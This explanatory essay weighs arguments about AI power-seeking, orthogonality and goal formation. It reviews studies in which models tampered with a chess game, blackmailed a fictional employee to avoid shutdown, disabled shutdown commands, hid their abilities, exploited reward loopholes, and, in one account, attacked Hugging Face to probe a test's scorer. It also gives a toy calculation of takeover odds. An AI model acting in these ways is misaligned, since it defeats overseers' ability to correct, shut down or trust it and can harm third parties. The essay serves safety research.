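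- **The agent gets a wider range of different options.** Here the number of options can mislead. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. Another lets the agent choose between a 1/3 chance of A with a 1/2 chance of B, and a 1/6 chance of A with a 2/3 chance of B. In every case the remaining 1/6 goes to C. The second path has more options, but a random agent takes it only half the time, because all that matters is whether it prefers A or B.

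Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary but maintains that they are still interesting. They imply that an agent may make sacrifices to gain power, as well as accept power that requires none. If an agent's abilities would grow in every direction, it will take some risk to gain them, as long as the risk is small enough. The results also cover several items on Bostrom's list, including information and survival. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which leaves the world much as it would be if the agent had been destroyed, and it also has other options.

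#### Why the prediction often fails

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of power over a set of outcomes. With the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the others equally likely. With the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected scores when there are ten outcomes.

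| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome scores 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Predicting which of the two powers an agent would prefer therefore requires knowing which kind of agent it is.

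The problem disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no utility function ranks any other situation above that. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future AI systems live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may have little predictive value. Even a strong chance of near-absolute power might not tempt an agent that already expects to do very well without it, or that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

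He also leaves open when one agent's power comes at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering pizza who will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. In his sense of power, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to fight over power only when they want different things and will not give way.

### Where the proofs agree

In all of these models, gaining an option or a resource without giving anything up never makes an agent do worse by its own goal and helps with many goals, and none of the critics disputes this.

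All the proofs also need an assumption about the agent's goals to go further. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that cares little or nothing about the region where people live. Turner and colleagues count shuffled versions of a reward function, and Gallow and Tarsney treat the agent's desires as random. Thorstad, building on Gallow's work, concludes that deriving dangerous power-seeking takes more than minimal assumptions about what an agent wants. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

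He would most like to know how often a random agent would seek power when it might fail and failure would leave it much worse off. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as a simple example shows. Suppose cooperating with people gives the agent a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a failed takeover scores 0. A successful takeover lets it choose the best of nine outcomes with scores drawn in the same way, and the best score averages 0.9. The chance that the agent prefers to attempt a takeover is then 0.9 times its chance of success, so 45% if it has an even chance and 9% if it has one chance in ten. But if its developers have managed to give it a goal for which cooperating always scores at least 0.95, it will never attempt a takeover at either of those odds.

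## Do the arguments hold for AI systems that are trained rather than programmed?

Bostrom and Omohundro mostly pictured a machine whose programmers write its goal into it. Companies instead train today's leading AI systems. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. After each attempt, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. The developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people like and, on tasks such as repairing a computer program, results that pass an automatic check.

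Developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards, and then find out how the resulting model behaves. Nobody can identify the trained network's goal by inspecting it, or replace that goal with another.

Training AI systems rather than programming them does not affect the possibility version of orthogonality, since a paperclip maximiser could exist whether or not any training method would produce one. For trained systems, the likelihood version depends on which goals training tends to produce.

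It is harder to judge whether trained systems fit the version of the orthogonality thesis that says pursuing one goal is no harder than pursuing another. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a mind with a "goal slot" separate from the processes that pursue the goal. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a mind able to take on any goal immediately has to keep information useful for all of them, while a network that specialises can drop most of it. This is a good reason to doubt that trained systems will have interchangeable goals. It does not show that wanting paperclips is harder than wanting human welfare, because a network that specialised in paperclips could drop just as much information.

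### How training could produce a bad goal

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that the original concern also applies to trained systems. A future general AI trained like today's most capable models, they argue, could learn to deceive people to get reward, and could develop unintended goals that it keeps pursuing outside training. Their argument relies on two ways training can go wrong, both of which researchers have seen in small systems, and doesn't require a programmer to specify a bad goal.

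A reward can measure something close to what the developers want, but not the thing itself. Thorstad gives the example of a system that was supposed to put a red toy brick on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick when it was released, so the system stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

In the other, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. An agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop as fast as it could, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. During training, "chop quickly" and "harvest sensibly" had led to the same behaviour, so both earned the same reward.

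Language models are also prone to the first kind of failure. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded language models for success in four games, each with a built-in loophole. In one game, the model could tamper with the reward itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to look for them. This modestly supports the likelihood version of orthogonality, since it shows that ordinary reward can teach a capable system something its trainers did not want. But the researchers put the loopholes there, and a learned habit of exploiting them falls well short of a lasting final goal.

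### Does it help that language models understand people?

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie was dangerous because it took every instruction literally, which language models seldom do. Thorstad tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best available. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and this would cause needless harm.

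The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a similar argument in 2023. According to Tarsney, they think that "language agents", planning systems built around a language model, are easier to align reliably than agents trained purely by reward, and therefore less risky. Thorstad adds that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to learn a silly lesson than one trained only on keys and chests.

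This is a strong reply to the genie argument. Arguments for catastrophe that depend on a superintelligence misunderstanding the request "cure cancer" are now hard to take seriously.

Thorstad's test is a weaker reply to the rest of the worry, because it shows only what GPT-4o writes when asked about an atrocity, and its developers had trained it to answer such questions well. The test doesn't show what a model does in the middle of a long task when a shortcut would earn it a higher score. Dung's fraudster understands lonely people very well, and a model can likewise know what its users want while its training has taught it to do something else. Language agents also differ less from agents trained by reward than they once did, because companies now use rewards to train language models for long tasks.

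### Are most of the goals that fit the training bad ones?

Many writers have tried to show, by counting possible goals, that training is likely, and not just able, to produce a bad goal. The May 2026 essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the reasoning. A superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is a good reason to think that training selects for those goals, people should expect it to miss them.

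Good behaviour during training may not rule out many of the goals a model could have. A model that wants to do its tasks well will earn high reward, but so might one that has different long-term goals and is preparing a treacherous turn. In a report on this possibility, Carlsmith noted that a model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward honestly, whereas a very wide range of long-term goals could lead it to do so deceptively. He put more trust in a looser argument that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a deceptive model, so the possibility deserves some weight. He admitted that this argument was "not especially principled".

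#### The argument that networks cannot learn to add

Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. A neural network can learn to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With numbers from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of ways to fill in a complete answer sheet has about 430 million digits, and fixing the 992 known answers removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Nearly all the remaining sheets are wrong about nearly every other sum. By the logic of counting, the trained network should therefore fail at sums it has not seen, but it gets them right.

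Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad answer sheets. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else, and the resulting networks did no better than chance on new examples. Such networks are often close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoids them. In the case Belrose and Pope describe, it produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

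Belrose and Pope trace the mistake in counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance. Thorstad's Dreamland objection to the power-seeking theorems relies on the same weakness. A draft of Belrose and Pope's essay inspired a memo by Alexander Turner, who proved the best-known of those theorems. Turner also criticised counting arguments in the memo, and said he thought the field of AI alignment was partly founded on confused ideas.

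Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a "true" goal that could be counted. They see talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour, as when we say that a frog aims at flies, although it also snaps at other small dark dots. They suggest studying which goal-like patterns appear in the training data and which of these carry over to new situations.

#### What the replies show

Several commenters answered that one should weight goals by how readily training finds them, rather than counting them all equally, and that training favours simple patterns. Addition is simpler than almost any set of wrong answers, so the weighted argument correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But many unwanted goals are simple too, and one commenter said that the unwanted outcomes still far outnumber the wanted ones under any weighting he found reasonable.

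Another commenter described an experiment that suggests this is too pessimistic. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right and ignored the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in only a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin, and not any of the many odd rules that would also have fitted those games.

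The defenders' best answer is that the coin program is too simple to be a good comparison. Moving the coin exposes a program that only goes right, because it then misses the coin and loses reward. A system that understood its own situation could have almost any goal and still pick up the coin, so no change to the games would reveal which goal it had. The commenter who made this point agreed that without such systems, the counting argument is negligible evidence. He also conceded that tracking a separate plan takes extra computation, which training may discourage.

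The unweighted count therefore fails, and the weighted version depends on facts about training that nobody has established. Belrose and Pope's own estimate, that the chance of such hidden goals arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, is also weakly supported. Their essay mainly shows that one family of arguments for expecting these goals is bad. They give only a few short paragraphs to the positive evidence about what networks tend to learn, and promise more detail later.

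*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar complaint. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction that AI will have alien preferences with an analogy to natural selection instead of a theory that data could refute.

### Is Amodei right about the classic argument?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026. He rejects both the view that trained AI could never turn on people and the view that it inevitably will. As he describes the second view, developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them. The model therefore learns that power is useful in general, applies this lesson to the real world and takes over. Amodei objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as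 a proof, and that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often such tidy stories turn out to be wrong.

Amodei's description is only partly accurate as history. In Omohundro's and Bostrom's versions, the machine has some goal and works out that power would help achieve it, rather than learning to seek power through practice. Most of the main writers also did not call catastrophe inevitable, and Carlsmith's first estimate of its probability was about 5%. The description fits Yudkowsky and Soares much better, at least in how confident they are.

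He then points to what he considers a hidden assumption, that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more complicated. A model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from human writing, and later training seems mostly to select among these. This training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone.

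In a reply quoted in a discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Yudkowsky denied that a paperclip maximiser is "monomaniacally" focused on anything. The person who quoted him thought Amodei had described the argument fairly. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* itself, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with another critic that Amodei had not engaged with the actual arguments.

Yudkowsky has a point about the number of goals. A machine with the goal of making paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would have just as much use for metal and energy as one that made only paperclips. A different sort of goal, such as not harming people or not breaking rules, could hold it back if that goal had enough weight. Amodei's remark that training can shape how a model does its work is therefore a better objection than his remark about monomania. It gives a reason to think that trained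 models will have the kind of restraint that Thorstad says keeps him from robbing a bank. No one yet knows whether that restraint would last when a model has much more to gain.

Amodei still sees a danger. In what he calls a more moderate and robust version of the argument, models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might take what it has read about morality to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for killing animals, or it might conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. This version hardly uses instrumental convergence. It relies on something like the likelihood version of orthogonality, except that the odd goals come from messy training instead of random choice.

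### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

If Omohundro was right, more capable systems should come to resemble expected-utility maximisers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, from getting a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed the models two descriptions at a time and asked which event they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options reversed, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

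They fitted each model's answers with a score for every event. Each score has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², because the same model may answer differently on different occasions. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 2 points and y averages 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When scores like these predict a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

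They compared models using a standard test of general knowledge as a measure of capability. The main results were as follows.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences among three events | Rarer in more capable models, and below 1% in the largest |
| Valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes | Closer in more capable models |
| Choosing the highest-scored option in open-ended questions | More common in more capable models, over 60% in the largest |
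| Similarity between different models' preferences | Greater among more capable models |
| Preference for outcomes that give an AI power by force | Lower in more capable models, with some exceptions |
| Preference for outcomes that give an AI power without force | Moderate, with no trend |
| Acceptance of future changes to the model's preferences | Lower in larger models |

Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three events, so a rate below 1% is far below chance. This is the best evidence so far for Omohundro's prediction about consistency, but it does not support his explanation. He expected an AI to remove its inconsistencies because they waste its resources, and nobody was exploiting these models' inconsistencies. The models may be more consistent because they have learned more from human writing about which events are good and bad.

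The questions also require the model to reply "A" or "B", so it cannot report a preferential gap, like the one between Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model could answer decisively about such a pair simply because it had to pick one.

#### Why do the models agree?

As models from different companies became more capable, they became more alike. If training could easily produce almost any goal, one might expect them to diverge. At first sight, their growing similarity counts against the likelihood version of the orthogonality thesis and in favour of critics who expect intelligent minds to converge.

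Mazeika and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that companies train their models on much the same text. If so, the result is only weak evidence about how intelligence affects values, because capable models trained on different text might agree just as closely on different values. Neither explanation affects the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis.

The models sometimes agree on things their makers would not want. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's answers to multiple-choice questions that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny favouring one country's people over another's. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o would act on these values. Still, nobody chose them, which is roughly what the likelihood version predicts.

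#### Did the models want power, or to keep their values?

The more capable models were generally more opposed to taking power by force, which does not fit a simple version of instrumental convergence in which the smartest systems want power most. However, the researchers asked which states of the world the models preferred, not what they would do to complete a difficult task, and an agent that dislikes power may still find it useful.

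A separate test came closer to Bostrom's idea of a means to an end. It used 20 small stories, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. Larger models tended to value the starting points according to where they led, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. So, at least in these stories, the larger models value some things for what they lead to. Instrumental convergence requires this, but the test does not show that different goals lead to the same means.

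The result on changing preferences looks like goal-content integrity. The researchers described futures in which a model's ranking of two events had reversed, and larger models rated these futures lower when the reversal was more severe. They noted that this does not mean present models actively resist changes. The ratings could also have nothing to do with protecting goals. A model that rates a famine as terrible will probably give a low rating to a future in which it prefers famines, just as most people would give a low rating to a future in which somebody else prefers them.

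### A small lesson that spreads

Amodei describes an Anthropic experiment in which training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour affected a model's whole character. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but put it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and afterwards it behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei writes that Claude had decided it must be a "bad person".

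The researchers stopped the wider misbehaviour by changing the instruction. They told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the training environments. The reward for cheating was the same, so the reward alone cannot explain the wider misbehaviour. Amodei hypothesises that a language model learns to play consistent characters when it learns to predict stories, and that if its character breaks rules, the model goes on to do the other things such a character would do.

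This finding bears on the likelihood version in two ways. It shows that a capable model can become broadly hostile by accident, which people who expect intelligent machines to be good would not predict. It also suggests that goals in trained models do not vary freely, because bad traits come together and good ones presumably do too. Characters who cheat, lie and sabotage are much more familiar from human fiction than characters who care only about paperclips. Anthropic relies on this tendency of traits to come together when it trains Claude on a long document describing the character it should have.

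Amodei gives no figures for how often the bad behaviour occurred, and "decided" overstates what a change in a network's outputs can show. But he says the experiment used the company's real training environments, which makes it more relevant than most laboratory tests.

### What have models done to reach their goals?

Researchers have also looked for instrumental convergence in models' actions. In an experiment that resembles Omohundro's example, researchers told language models to beat a very strong chess program, and some models tampered with the game instead of playing better. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%.

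In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude played an assistant in a fictional company and learned that it was about to be shut down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee who controlled the decision. Models from the other major companies often did the same. In another study, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models occasionally disabled the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In other experiments, models hid their abilities or behaved differently when people seemed to be watching.

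#### The case of the signing chimpanzee

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, urge caution about this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, many people concluded that she had composed a phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

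Summerfield and colleagues complain that studies of AI misbehaviour also rely too much on striking anecdotes. People often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to the lack of harmless comparisons, without which researchers cannot tell self-preservation from confusion about conflicting instructions. A model told to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut down may sometimes carry on, as if it wanted to survive. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between them in the same way, and nobody would call that dangerous. The chess study has a milder form of the problem, because its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might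 just be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept, however, that the figure for o3 shows real tampering.

The blackmail scenario's designers acknowledged that it put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the scenario shows what a model can do, but very little about how often a model would do it elsewhere. They compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster does not show how he behaves at home.

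Amodei answers that a model's real training may contain similar traps, which its developers will recognise only afterwards. This is a fair reason to run such experiments, but it does not make their results forecasts. The comparison with an actor is only partly reassuring, because what an actor does in character has real effects if a company gives him access to its email and bank account.

On instrumental convergence, these studies support the claim that some trained systems sometimes pursue a convergent means, such as staying in operation, when it is plainly useful for their current goal. They do not show that systems with many different final goals do so without heavy prompting. The chess result supports the thesis less than it seems to, because rewriting the board is a shortcut to the assigned goal and gives the model no power outside the game.

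#### The agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. This was an attack on a real victim, not one staged for a paper about misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions.

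METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the text reposted by beSpacific. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports their conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

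This is the clearest example yet of agents seeking information, access and allies to do better at a narrow task, at somebody else's expense. It supports what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will actually pursue useful means, and it weakens Pinker's suggestion that such behaviour requires an inherited desire to dominate. It is weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents were reportedly trying to get a better score on one test, not lasting control over anyone.

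Other explanations are possible. Training that rewards passing automatic checks could teach a model to attack the checker out of habit, without reasoning that the attack would serve a final goal. The loophole experiment with the four games shows how that might begin. The test itself involved breaking into computer systems, so the agents extended an activity they had been given rather than inventing one. Because the agents were messaging one another, the 700 participants did not all decide independently. At least one agent called the attack malicious and refused to join in, according to a transcript quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

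Another commenter there criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms on which it gave the investigators access. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, a few days of reading transcripts can more easily show what reasons the agents gave than what caused them to act. METR seems to be aware of this, as it has asked companies to investigate what "motives" (its quotation marks) lie behind such incidents and how training produced them.

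### What if models lose their goals instead of protecting them?

A paperclip maximiser is dangerous partly because it never stops pursuing its goal, whereas present AI agents may drift away from theirs. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study the tendency of agents to drift from their assigned goal as they work for a long time without supervision. They note that this drift is hard to detect because a gradual shift in the goal may change an agent's behaviour only slightly.

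Goal-content integrity predicts that a capable agent will protect its goal. An agent that drifts has lost track of its goal, unlike Miller's AI, which weighs up a change to its goal and accepts it in a bargain with its programmers. Such drift is evidence against treating today's agents as the firm goal-pursuers of the early texts. However, the objective in an instruction is not necessarily the agent's final goal, so an agent could drift from the instructed objective while keeping its final goal.

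An incoherent agent could still cause an accident, for example by forgetting its instructions while running a power station, but it would be unlikely to carry out a plan lasting years. Amodei expects models to become more coherent as they improve, because long tasks require it. If he is right, companies will be working to remove one of the main differences between their products and the machines Omohundro and Bostrom described.
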